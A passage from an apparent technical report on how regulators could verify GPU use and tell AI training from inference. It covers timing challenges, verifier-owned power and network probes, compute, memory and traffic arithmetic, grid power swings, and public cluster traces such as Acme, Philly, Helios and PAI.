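The features are also designed to protect a cloud customer. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues describe confidential computing as a promise to protect code and data from a privileged cloud operator. A regulator, however, may be dealing with a company that is both customer and operator, owns the building, and can take its chips apart at leisure. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what its confidential mode defends against, and that researchers have broken such protections cheaply. Gu and colleagues add that NVIDIA's version has proprietary components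 and undocumented functions, which a rival state would find hard to accept.

Confidential computing also reduces performance. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), written by employees of a confidential computing vendor, reports measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but serving a language model lost 13 to 27% of its throughput, mainly because data moved more slowly between the chip and the server. Collecting NVML readings adds almost no overhead, but the overhead would become substantial if a verifier had to switch on confidential computing to trust them.

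### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues look at what a verifier could learn without any of the three guarantees. In their hardest case, the operator may have modified both the server and the GPU's firmware, so any counter could be false. The verifier therefore ignores the counters, sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and times the reply. A GPU that is busy with something else answers late, and modified software can't make it calculate faster than its hardware allows.

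They build four kinds of challenge, which they call primitives:

- *Proof of work.* The GPU looks for an input *x* whose hash *H(x)* falls below a target. Guessing is the only practical method, so if a fraction *p* of guesses succeed, the search takes 1/*p* guesses on average. The chosen hash function also needs a lot of memory.
- *Verifiable delay function.* The GPU squares a large number again and again. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. The GPU works on many such chains side by side.
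- *Matrix multiplication.* The GPU multiplies large random matrices, which occupies the tensor cores. More than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models is of this kind.
- *Memory residency.* The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash of that data combined with a nonce. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link.

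The verifier can check an answer much faster than the GPU can find it. In the matrix test, each matrix has *n* = 32,768 rows and columns, and multiplying two takes about 2*n*³, or 70 trillion, operations. To check that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 6*n*² operations. A wrong answer passes one such check at most half the time, and it passes all five checks that Monfared and colleagues use at most one time in 32. The five checks need about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

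For challenges that run continuously, the verifier sets a minimum solution rate, λ, and accepts the GPU's behavior if the average time per round is at most 1/λ. If the required rate is one solution every two seconds, an average of three seconds per round would count as a deviation.

The experiments ran these challenges alongside language models. On a T4, an older data-center GPU, proof of work slowed moderately alongside a model with 1.1 billion weights and slowed more alongside one with 7 billion. Matrix multiplication on an H100 also slowed more with larger models. Proof-of-work times have to be averaged over many solutions because luck plays a large part in each search. The times follow an exponential distribution, in which the typical spread is as large as the average, so even an average over 300 solutions is uncertain by about 6%. The delay function's times varied much less.

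The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory than when it was on the GPU, too large a gap to be noise. When they loaded a model with 72 billion weights, part of the data no longer fit on the GPU and replies slowed noticeably.

Over ten minutes of monitoring, the three computing challenges used extra power and memory, and the hash and delay puzzles noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it needs 60 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100, so a company lawfully serving a large model would fail it just as a company secretly training one would. The test seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle or promised to use only for small models.

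For workload classification, the main limitation is that all four challenges detect load but not what kind of workload is causing it. The language models in these experiments were only running inference, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as a study of how to detect training. Monfared and colleagues also did not set thresholds or measure false-alarm or detection rates, which they leave to future work.

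An operator might also forward a challenge to another chip. Small rounding differences can reveal which model of GPU did a calculation, but not which individual GPU, and Monfared and colleagues allow help from an identical one. That would be a serious gap at a company with thousands of H100s, where a spare chip could answer for a busy one. A verifier could challenge every declared chip at once so that none is spare, but undeclared chips could still help.

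### Sensors that the verifier owns

A verifier's own probe avoids much of this problem. The operator can't change its readings by replacing a driver or library, it works on chips of any make, and the verifier doesn't have to trust NVIDIA's firmware. Until chips offer better guarantees, it is probably the most realistic source of trustworthy readings when the operator owns the hardware.

The drawback of these probes is that the verifier's staff have to enter the data center to attach and seal them, then come back to inspect and replace them. A domestic regulator can get that access by law, but a state may be much less willing to let a rival's technicians work next to its most valuable computers.

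Upkeep grows with the number of probes. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with eight to a server has 1,250 servers. If each server has one probe and probes last ten years on average (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), about 125 would fail every year, or one every three days. Each failure leaves a server unobserved until someone repairs or replaces the probe, and an operator can cause failures on purpose. Putting probes on racks instead would reduce the number needed, but each reading would combine signals from several servers.

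An operator left alone with the equipment could bypass even a probe that the verifier owns, by running a second power cable outside the clamp or a second network cable around a tap. The readings also have to leave the building, often over the operator's network, so they need the same signatures and nonces as readings from a chip.

Sampling could make the arrangement affordable. If a forbidden run occupies 125 of the 1,250 servers, probes on 30 servers chosen at random would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. The operator must not know which servers have probes, or it could move the training to the others. To hide the probes, the verifier could fit identical sealed boxes to all 1,250 servers, leave most empty, and move the probes around during inspections.

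## How pretraining and inference differ in compute, memory and communication

A worked example shows how far training and inference differ in arithmetic, memory use and traffic between chips. It assumes a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token, running on NVIDIA H100s. The model has 70 billion weights and the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B (80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide). An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move 3.35 terabytes a second between that memory and its processing units.

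### Arithmetic

When a token passes through a layer, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. With two operations per weight, the forward pass takes about 2*N* operations per token in a model with *N* weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many because, as *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a model for computer code, explains, the chip has to calculate gradients for a layer's inputs as well as for its weights. The input gradients carry the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token, the rule used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

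For the 70-billion-weight model, this comes to 140 billion operations per token in inference and 420 billion in training. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Running the finished model on 45 trillion tokens would take just as many.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. *CWM* counts 6*SdL* operations per token for attention in training, where *S* is the length of the text in tokens, *d* the model's width and *L* the number of layers. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8% to the 420 billion operations. At 131,072 tokens, it more than doubles the total. The ratio remains three to one because the backward pass through attention also takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

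LoRA lowers the ratio of training compute to inference compute. The chip still has to compute gradients for each layer's inputs, but it can skip the gradients for the frozen weights, which leaves roughly 4*N* operations per token, or twice as many as inference.

### Memory

Inference needs the weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training needs much more memory, mainly because of the optimizer. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each change. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory, adds up the requirements for a common setup in which chips calculate with 16-bit numbers but update a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights.

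| Item in memory | Bytes per weight | Total for 70 billion weights | Does inference need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | Yes |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB | No |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | No |
| Average of the gradients | 4 | 280 GB | No |
| Average of the squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB | No |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB | 140 GB |

Training also has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass. *ZeRO* gives the example of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, which fill only 3 gigabytes. A GPU with 32 gigabytes still could not train the model with the standard software of the time, because the 16 bytes per weight come to 24 gigabytes and the intermediate results need more than the remaining 8.

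Inference also needs a lot of memory to cache intermediate results for the text in progress, so that the chips don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. With Llama 3's dimensions, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so an 8,000-token conversation needs 2.6 gigabytes. A hundred such conversations need about 260 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the weights.

The eightfold difference in the table is hard to observe on a single chip. Fourteen H100s could just hold the 1,120 gigabytes of data needed for training, but a run on a thousand chips can store about 1.1 gigabytes on each and use the remaining memory for intermediate results. An inference server can fill its spare memory with cache, so memory may be close to full in both cases. GPU memory use during training can also be misleadingly low. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement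 of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model with software that moved much of this data from the GPUs to the servers' main memory. LoRA needs gradients and averages only for its small added matrices, so its memory use can be close to that of inference.

### Traffic between chips

In large training runs, the chips usually pool their gradients by an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all copies of the model and returns the total to each. In the common ring method, chips pass pieces of the data around a circle. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the traffic for *n* chips with *G* bytes of gradients each:

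bytes sent and received per chip = 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *G*.

Suppose 1,024 H100s hold 64 copies of the example model, with each copy spread over 16 chips. Each chip holds a sixteenth of the 140 gigabytes of gradients, or 8.75 gigabytes, and combines them with those of the 63 matching chips in the other copies. To do this, it sends and receives about 17 gigabytes at every step. The whole cluster therefore moves nearly 18 terabytes every few seconds for weeks.

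The text that enters and leaves an inference server is tiny by comparison. A server that handles 25 requests a second, each totaling 1,000 tokens of prompt and response, exchanges about 100 kilobytes of text a second with its users. Even if a verifier overestimated this traffic by a factor of a thousand, it would still be too small to mistake for the gradients of a large model.

### The rhythm of a training step

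These differences produce a pattern over time within each training step. If the 1,024 chips process 4 million tokens per update, a step requires 1.7 × 10^18 operations, which the chips can finish in about four seconds. The table gives estimates for each stage. The times for the forward and backward passes are totals over all the smaller portions of text in the step.

| Stage | What limits its speed | Approximate time | Power draw |
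|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Arithmetic | 1.4 seconds | Near the chip's rating |
| Backward pass | Arithmetic | 2.7 seconds | Near the chip's rating |
| Gradient exchange | Network | Up to 0.34 seconds | Can fall close to idle |
| Optimizer update | Memory speed | 0.04 seconds | Brief dip |

The time for the gradient exchange is based on a rate of 50 gigabytes a second per chip. Well-written software starts sending gradients while the backward pass is still producing others, so part of the exchange overlaps with computation. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that most such jobs still have a significant wait at the end of each step, because no chip can go on until all have finished. Less often, the chips also pause to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets the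 run resume after a failure.

The optimizer update is different because it does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. For each weight, Adam reads about 14 bytes (the gradient, the 32-bit weight and the two averages), performs about a dozen operations, and writes about 14 bytes back, which gives an arithmetic intensity of about 0.5. An H100 could do roughly 300 tensor-core operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The tensor cores are idle during the update, and power falls.

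Gargiulo and Kulp recorded this as a brief, deep dip in the current drawn by an H200. They expected memory speed to be the cause but did not test it separately. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from Meta that fit their explanation. Lowering the power limit on NVIDIA GB200 chips from 1,200 to 1,000 watts caused no loss of memory speed, which suggests that work limited by memory does not use all the power available to a chip.

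Large runs may make the dip harder to detect. The 0.04 seconds in the table applies when the 16 chips that hold each copy of the model update all 70 billion weights among themselves. If the operator divides the update among all 1,024 chips, each finishes in less than a thousandth of a second. A counter read once a second would usually miss the dip in either case. The dip is probably easiest to detect when a single GPU updates a whole model by itself, as in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

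### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference also has a pattern, with two phases. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes prefill, which reads the prompt, as a single forward pass over all its tokens. Decode, which writes the answer, takes one forward pass per token, and these passes have to run one after another because each new token depends on the one before it.

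Prefill and decode use a chip very differently. Suppose four H100s serve the example model and receive a prompt of 2,000 tokens. In prefill, reading the 140 gigabytes of weights from memory takes about 10 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for all 2,000 tokens takes about 175 milliseconds. Arithmetic is therefore the bottleneck, as it is in a training step's forward pass, and power draw is high. In decode, the chips read the same 140 gigabytes to produce a single token, which again takes about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the tensor cores are idle nearly all the time.

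Operators reduce this waste by generating many answers at once, so that one pass over the weights produces a token for each. Each weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the arithmetic intensity of a forward pass is at most about equal to the number of tokens in it. That is about 1 for a single conversation and at most about 64 for 64 conversations, still well below the 300 or so at which an H100's computing speed becomes the limit. Processing a 2,000-token prompt far exceeds that threshold, as does a typical training pass, and this similarity causes most of the difficulty simple classifiers have in telling inference from training.

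A busy server mixes the two phases, and its power draw settles at a fairly high level. Vercellino and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B on a server whose four H100s and CPUs are rated at 3.52 kilowatts in total. Power draw leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests a second, with occasional sudden drops.

The evidence is mixed on whether training draws more power than inference. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements by Patel and colleagues in cloud data centers, where training peaked within about 3% of the available power and inference stayed about 21% below it. But in their own year-long simulations, a data center for inference peaked at 80% of its rated power, while one that ran a mix of training jobs peaked at 73%. The training jobs were LoRA fine-tuning and a small image model, with settings that did not keep the GPUs fully busy, so a well-tuned pretraining run would probably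 draw more. However, a verifier can't assume that every training run is well tuned, especially one that the operator wants to hide.

### Swings in a building's power

In an ordinary data center, thousands of unrelated jobs speed up and slow down at different times. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting power fluctuations tend to average out, while those of a synchronized training run add up. If 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kilowatt, their total typically varies by about 100 kilowatts when they vary independently and by 10,000 kilowatts when they vary in step.

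*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply for training racks, reports that an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when training pauses for communication. For a job on 50,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each, that would be a drop of 28 megawatts. Choukse and colleagues, who had readings from real training jobs, report that power swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the run they analyzed, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. A cycle therefore lasted between a third of a second and five seconds, a range that includes the four-and-a-half-second step in the example.

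Outsiders have measured such swings without the operator's help. In July 2025 the utility Dominion Energy noticed power rising and falling by 10 to 15 megawatts about every two and a half seconds on a transmission line in Virginia. Another line had just failed, and the swings looked like a sign of instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced them to a data center rated at 100 megawatts, whose power draw had been swinging since before the failure. The frequency of the swings had changed over the previous year. It was 0.7 cycles a second in the summer of 2024 and reached 0.4 only after nearly a year, though 0.2 was the most common.

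Synchronized training should produce a regular oscillation like this one, and a change in its frequency could mean a new model or batch size. But Mishra and colleagues do not identify the workload, and other causes can produce a regular oscillation too. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) describe an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second that lasted two hours and turned out to come from a data center's backup power equipment. They also point out that a recorder at the grid connection may be unable to distinguish a fall in computing from a switch to backup power. Even in a real training job, the largest power swings can come from inference. Vercellino and colleagues trained an image model on 16 servers whose combined power moved between 12 and 48 kilowatts, and the swings were widest when training paused to generate test images.

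The absence of power swings is even weaker evidence, because operators have good reasons to remove them. Malik (2026) reported in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that some batteries installed to absorb the swings needed replacing within months or even weeks. Utilities have also begun to limit the swings. Southern Company, for example, allows a facility no more than 10 megawatts of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

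Meta's solution is a program that does pointless arithmetic on each GPU whenever training leaves it idle. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program eliminated the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%. The operator turns it on with a single setting. NVIDIA's GB200 can also enforce a minimum power draw in hardware. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%.

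Where the power swings are smoothed affects what a verifier can measure. Batteries or an *EasyRider* supply in the rack hide the swings from the grid but leave them visible to a probe on a GPU's own cable. Meta's program fills the gaps on the GPU, so the probe would record the filler too. An operator could adopt either for ordinary engineering reasons, so a verifier would have a hard time treating it as evidence of concealment.

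### Workloads that break the simple rules

Training has a high arithmetic intensity and decode a low one, but intensity alone did not separate training from all other work when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on an H100 NVL before building their classifier. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran, 101 (35%) fell within the range that training occupied. Decode stayed outside it because memory speed limited it. Image classifiers entered the range as their batch size grew, and the vision transformer was in it even at a batch size of one. Prefill in 32-bit arithmetic had almost the same intensity as training.

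Rahman and Tajdari chose difficult cases on purpose, so the 35% is not a false-alarm rate. They also used small models such as GPT-2 and compared them with training in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large runs mostly use fewer bits per number. But the overlap should persist in larger models, because intensity depends mainly on how many tokens the chip handles in one pass, and a long prompt can supply as many as a training batch. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a classifier needs to follow the readings over time.

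Some inference consists almost entirely of prefill. A company that sorts millions of documents into categories might feed the model 2,000 tokens for each one-word answer. Its chips would run near full power for days, with little of the idle time that a chatbot's chips have at night. Some operators also assign prefill and decode to separate chips, so an ordinary chatbot can produce the same readings on its prefill chips. Unlike training, this work involves no gradient exchange or optimizer update.

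Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic relative to their size than dense models, because they send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights. Choukse and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. By the 2*N* rule, inference takes about 74 billion operations per token, roughly half as many as the dense model needs. Yet the weights would fill 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 1,120 gigabytes needed to train the dense model. A verifier who doesn't know which model is running therefore can't use total memory to distinguish training from inference.

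Heavy traffic between chips doesn't prove training either. When a model is too large for one chip, operators often split every layer across several chips, which then combine their partial results twice per layer. For the example model on eight chips, each chip sends about 4.6 megabytes per token. At 10,000 prompt tokens a second, that is 46 gigabytes a second, about ten times the average rate of the gradient exchange in the training example. Inside one server, this traffic stays on NVLink, where a network tap can't record it. If the operator spreads the model over several servers, the tap would record heavy traffic without any training. Timing can still help distinguish the two, because this traffic comes in small bursts at every layer, while gradients come in a large exchange once per training step.

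Training can also do without frequent exchanges between groups of chips. If each group trained its own copy of the example model for 500 steps before comparing results with the others, the groups would communicate about every 38 minutes instead of every four and a half seconds, and average traffic between them would fall by a factor of 500. The groups' steps could also drift out of sync, so the building's power would swing less. Choukse and colleagues note that such loosely synchronized methods have reduced accuracy and made training converge less reliably. The chips inside each group would still exchange data at every step, but that traffic might never reach a network tap, because a single rack can hold a whole copy of the example model. Meta's GB200 racks, for instance, connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, which is enough.

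The remaining sign is energy use, which Rahman and Tajdari consider the hardest to disguise. They argue that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that no operator can avoid this without giving up the weight updates. The argument puts a strong limit on what an operator can hide during full training, though for LoRA the factor is closer to two. But a verifier can use it to detect training only if they know the number of tokens, because a fully loaded H100 draws about the same power whether it trains or reads prompts. In an hour, it could train the example model on 3.4 million tokens or read 10.3 million tokens of prompts, using about the same amount of energy.

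Decode makes the comparison harder still. Four H100s generating a single answer produce at most about 96 tokens a second, while the same number of chips in a training cluster processes about 3,800. Even if the chips drew only their idle power during decode, which was about a tenth of their rating in Vercellino and colleagues' tests, the answer would use about four times as much energy per token as training. Energy per token falls sharply when the chips generate 64 answers at once. The verifier therefore needs to know the number of prompt tokens, the number of answer tokens, and how many answers were generated at once. Most of that information is in the operator's logs. A tap on the cables that leave the cluster could provide a rough check on the amount of text, but it would miss the hidden reasoning that many models generate before they answer, and any text the operator generates for its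 own use.

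## What public records of GPU clusters teach

Real clusters run steady, well-tuned jobs that are easy to classify, but also jobs that crash after a minute and jobs that reserve a GPU and never use it. The best public evidence about this mix comes from cluster traces, which are published logs of the jobs on a cluster over weeks or months. The core of a trace is data from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. This data shows when each job started and stopped, how many GPUs it requested and how it ended. Some traces also include readings from the chips. Researchers release traces mostly to help others design better schedulers, so anyone studying how to detect training has to use data published for a different purpose.

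### Naming the model on MIT's cluster

Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, released monitoring logs from an MIT cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned part of this data into a public contest in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. Only about a thousandth of the data has labels, which Tang and colleagues produced by running well-known neural networks and marking each job by hand.

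The labeled set contains 3,430 jobs from ten model families: four for images, two for language and four for graphs (networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule). These families divide into 26 classes when variants are counted separately. The contest data include about 60 seconds of readings for each GPU from seven sensors, which cover GPU and memory utilization, free and used memory, two temperatures and power. Each sensor has 540 samples, or nine a second.

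The best classifier was a random forest trained on summary statistics rather than raw readings. For each clip, Tang and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of the seven sensors rose and fell together, and how much each sensor varied on its own. The resulting 21 pair values and 7 individual values replaced 3,780 readings. The forest correctly classified 93.02% of test clips from the middle of a job and 90 to 91% of clips from random moments, but only 82% of clips from the first minute, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every model. A neural network designed for sequences reached 92.09% on the middle clips.

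The contest task was to name the type of model being trained, and no operator was trying to hide anything. Every labeled job was a training job, so the results don't show whether a program can tell training from inference. The 95% accuracy figure behind Ansari's "currently deployable" rating seems to come from the same collection.

The contest's scores may be too high even for its own task. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs yielded about 18,000 clips. Tang and colleagues put 80% of the clips in the fitting set and the rest in the test set, and they do not mention keeping clips from the same job together. If clips from the same job were split between the two sets, the test set includes near copies of clips the classifier learned from. The classes are also very uneven in size. U-Net, an image network, accounts for 1,431 jobs and the four graph networks together for 131, so a classifier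 could fail on every graph network and probably lose only a few points of accuracy.

### Records from working clusters

Four larger traces come from clusters in daily use. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) studies Philly, a service on which Microsoft's product groups trained models for tasks such as speech recognition. Hu, Sun and colleagues released Helios, a trace from the Chinese AI company SenseTime, with *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021). *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues) describes PAI, Alibaba's machine-learning platform. The most relevant trace comes from Acme, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion weights. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development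 in the Datacenter* (2024) analyzes six months of Acme's logs.

| Trace | Period | GPUs | Jobs | Chip readings | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | October–December 2017 | 2,490 | 96,260 | Once a minute | Only training jobs |
| Helios (SenseTime) | April–September 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | None | No telemetry |
| PAI (Alibaba) | July–August 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | Utilization and memory | Obscured job names |
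| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | March–August 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | Every 15 seconds | No serving of users |

These traces are old. Even the newest, Acme, comes from A100s, the generation before the H100. The definition of a job also varies between traces. Hu and colleagues point out that Philly's scheduler retried failed jobs and counted all the attempts as one job. Philly's longest job took about 60 days over three attempts, of which the successful one took about 25.

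Newer records fill some of the gaps. In 2026 Alibaba released a trace from clusters that run large generative models alongside older kinds of model, such as recommendation systems. For language-model serving, Vercellino and colleagues cite BurstGPT, a log of ChatGPT and GPT-4 use, and a 2023 inference trace from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both record users' requests, not chip readings, but a researcher can replay the requests on a test server and measure what the chips do. *ServeGen* (2025) characterizes production serving and generates artificial workloads.

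*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers chip readings from Perlmutter, a US scientific supercomputer, for the month of March 2025. The readings include tensor-core activity and NVLink traffic, sampled every ten seconds. Vercellino and colleagues published a set of power profiles in January 2026, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) added more GPU power traces in October. Judging by their descriptions, none of these datasets has a separate label for reinforcement learning (RL) post-training. Helios does include RL, but from 2020, well before developers used it on language models at today's scale.

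### Many small failures and a few giant jobs

Most jobs on these clusters were short, and a large share never finished. The median job in Acme lasted two minutes, and about 40% of jobs failed. In Helios, the median GPU job lasted 206 seconds, and 37.6% of jobs ended early. In Philly, 30.7% ended early, and those jobs used about 55% of the GPU time. Ending early doesn't always mean failure, because users often stop a job once the model is good enough or the run clearly won't succeed. In Helios, users canceled up to about 70% of jobs that used 64 or more GPUs.

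In these clusters, a minority of jobs used most of the GPU time. More than half of the GPU jobs in each Helios cluster ran on a single GPU, but they used only 3 to 12% of the GPU time. The imbalance was more extreme in Kalos, one of Acme's two clusters. Pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs there and used 94.0% of the GPU time, while evaluation (testing models on standard tasks) made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8%.

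The rarity of pretraining jobs mostly helps a verifier. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, of which some 640 were pretraining. That is three to four a day, which a small team could examine individually. But accuracy per job means little when one class is rare. A classifier that missed every pretraining job would still be right about 97% of the jobs, and wrong about 94% of the GPU time. Scores should therefore also be weighted by GPU-hours.

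The share of GPU time that small jobs use depends on the cluster's business. In PAI, single-GPU jobs took more than 68% of the GPU time, so a verifier who ignored small jobs there would have missed most of the computing.

A large training run also appears in the logs as a series of shorter jobs, because the operator restarts it from its last checkpoint as a new job after each failure. Fewer than 5% of jobs in either Acme cluster lasted more than a day, which the Shanghai researchers attribute to frequent failures during pretraining. Infrastructure faults caused only 11% of the failures but accounted for more than 82% of the GPU time in failed jobs. Jobs that failed because of an NVLink fault, for example, used 800 GPUs on average and had typically run for two and a half hours. A rule that flags only jobs lasting a week would miss such a run. The verifier has to link the jobs that belong to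 the same run, and it can't treat every interruption as suspicious, because honest runs are often interrupted too.

### Busy chips, idle chips and shared chips

Median GPU utilization ranged from 4% in PAI to 48% in Philly and 97% and 99% in Acme's two clusters. On a cluster like PAI, a language-model training run would stand out because its chips were busy. A classifier fitted to such data might detect little more than high utilization, and it would then fail in a data center where inference keeps the chips just as busy.

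The Philly data also shows how much a job's surroundings affect its readings. Philly gave each job exclusive use of its GPUs, but different jobs could share a server. In a controlled test, Jeon and colleagues used the same program to train the image model ResNet-50 on two GPUs in each setup. Utilization was 57.7% when both GPUs were in one server and 49.6% when they were in separate servers. It fell to about 37% when other jobs ran on the same servers, because the jobs competed for the links between components.

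Acme's more detailed counters suggest that pretraining does not keep hardware constantly and intensely busy. Although utilization was close to 100%, a finer measure of how much of each chip was active had a median of only about 40%. Low average network traffic is weak evidence against training. In the other cluster, Seren, the network cards were idle more than 60% of the time and rarely used more than a quarter of their bandwidth, even though pretraining took 69.5% of the GPU time.

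Software updates can change the readings too. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* compares two versions of the laboratory's training software on the same 123-billion-parameter model, running on 2,048 GPUs with readings taken every millisecond. The second version ran about 16% faster, had fewer idle periods, and needed much less memory for intermediate results. A classifier that had learned the first version's idle periods might not recognize the second, even though the laboratory changed the software purely for speed.

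Jobs are also harder to classify when they share a GPU, because a counter for the whole chip mixes their activity. PAI let users request a fraction of a GPU, and the average request was 0.7 GPUs. This problem may be becoming less common, because sharing is rare in Alibaba's newer clusters and a large language model leaves little room on a GPU for other jobs.

### Science and machine learning at Indiana University

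University clusters run AI alongside other workloads, so a classifier must first separate the two. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues analyzed 295,470 jobs on two Indiana University systems between July 2020 and March 2023. All the jobs requested GPUs, but 53% never used one. Mean GPU utilization was 11% across all jobs and 26% among those that used their GPUs.

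The averages are so low partly because of how Weakley and colleagues calculated them. For a job that holds *N* GPUs for a time *T*, they multiply each program's utilization by its running time, add up the results, and divide by *N* × *T*. Suppose a job reserves four GPUs for ten hours, and its only program keeps one GPU 80% busy for five hours. The job's utilization is 0.8 × 5 / (4 × 10), or 10%.

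To find out what the jobs were for, a panel of specialists examined 645 applications along with descriptions of the research projects, and judged 53% of the applications to be part of AI work. AI applications ran for a total of 1.16 million hours, or about 4.0 hours per run, and other applications ran for 0.69 million hours, or about 2.8 hours per run. The running times therefore overlap too much to separate the two kinds of work. Weakley and colleagues also set out to compare GPU utilization, but the figures they give for AI and non-AI applications cover only running time and number of runs, so we can't tell from them whether a utilization counter distinguishes a neural network from a climate simulation.

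The account of the monitoring system may be more useful to a verifier than the averages. When two jobs ran side by side on one machine, the system sometimes recorded the activity of both GPUs under each job. On the newer machine, the scheduler numbered the GPUs in the opposite order from the hardware, so the monitoring software collected data from the wrong ones. The staff fixed both problems, but nobody had been trying to deceive them. Any scheme that attributes chip-hours to particular jobs has to allow for honest errors like these.

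### Training and inference power in Microsoft's cloud

*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of training and inference in production. The team wanted to fit more servers into Microsoft's existing power supply, and built a system called POLCA to do it for inference. To measure the spare power capacity, they recorded the power draw of whole rows of racks every two seconds.

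Besides the 18-point gap in peak power that Vercellino and colleagues cite, Patel and colleagues found a larger difference in short-term power swings. Training power could jump by 37.5% of the available capacity within two seconds, but inference power by only 9%. Inference power followed a daily cycle as users came and went.

This contrast would have been less clear on a single server. When an inference server began reading a prompt, its GPUs often reached or exceeded their rated power, much as they did in training. Across a row of racks, these inference peaks mostly averaged out because they came at different times. A crude meter on the row can therefore detect a difference between training and inference that a precise sensor on one server would miss.

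It is less clear how well the result applies to other data centers. Microsoft normalized the numbers and published only part of the data. The inference cluster ran an interactive service rather than bulk work such as sorting documents. The training figures come from large synchronized jobs, and Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings grow with job size. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on a single server, power between steps fell to 75% of the GPUs' rated power for one model, 50% for another, and 20%, the idle level, for the third.

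Patel and colleagues describe an obstacle to any plan for cloud companies to report on their customers. When a customer rents a virtual machine, the customer usually controls the GPU, and the cloud company loses access to the driver's fast counters. The company can still query the GPU by a separate route, but NVIDIA's interface for this takes five seconds or more per reading and sometimes fails without reporting an error. The company can also still read server and row power every few seconds. Its classifier may therefore have to work with slower data than most researchers use.

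### Scale, labels and honest users

None of the four older traces comes close to frontier scale. The largest run that the Shanghai researchers profiled used 2,048 GPUs. Acme, Philly, Helios and PAI together had about 20,000 GPUs, fewer than some single pretraining runs use now. The proposed public observatory would partly fill this gap.

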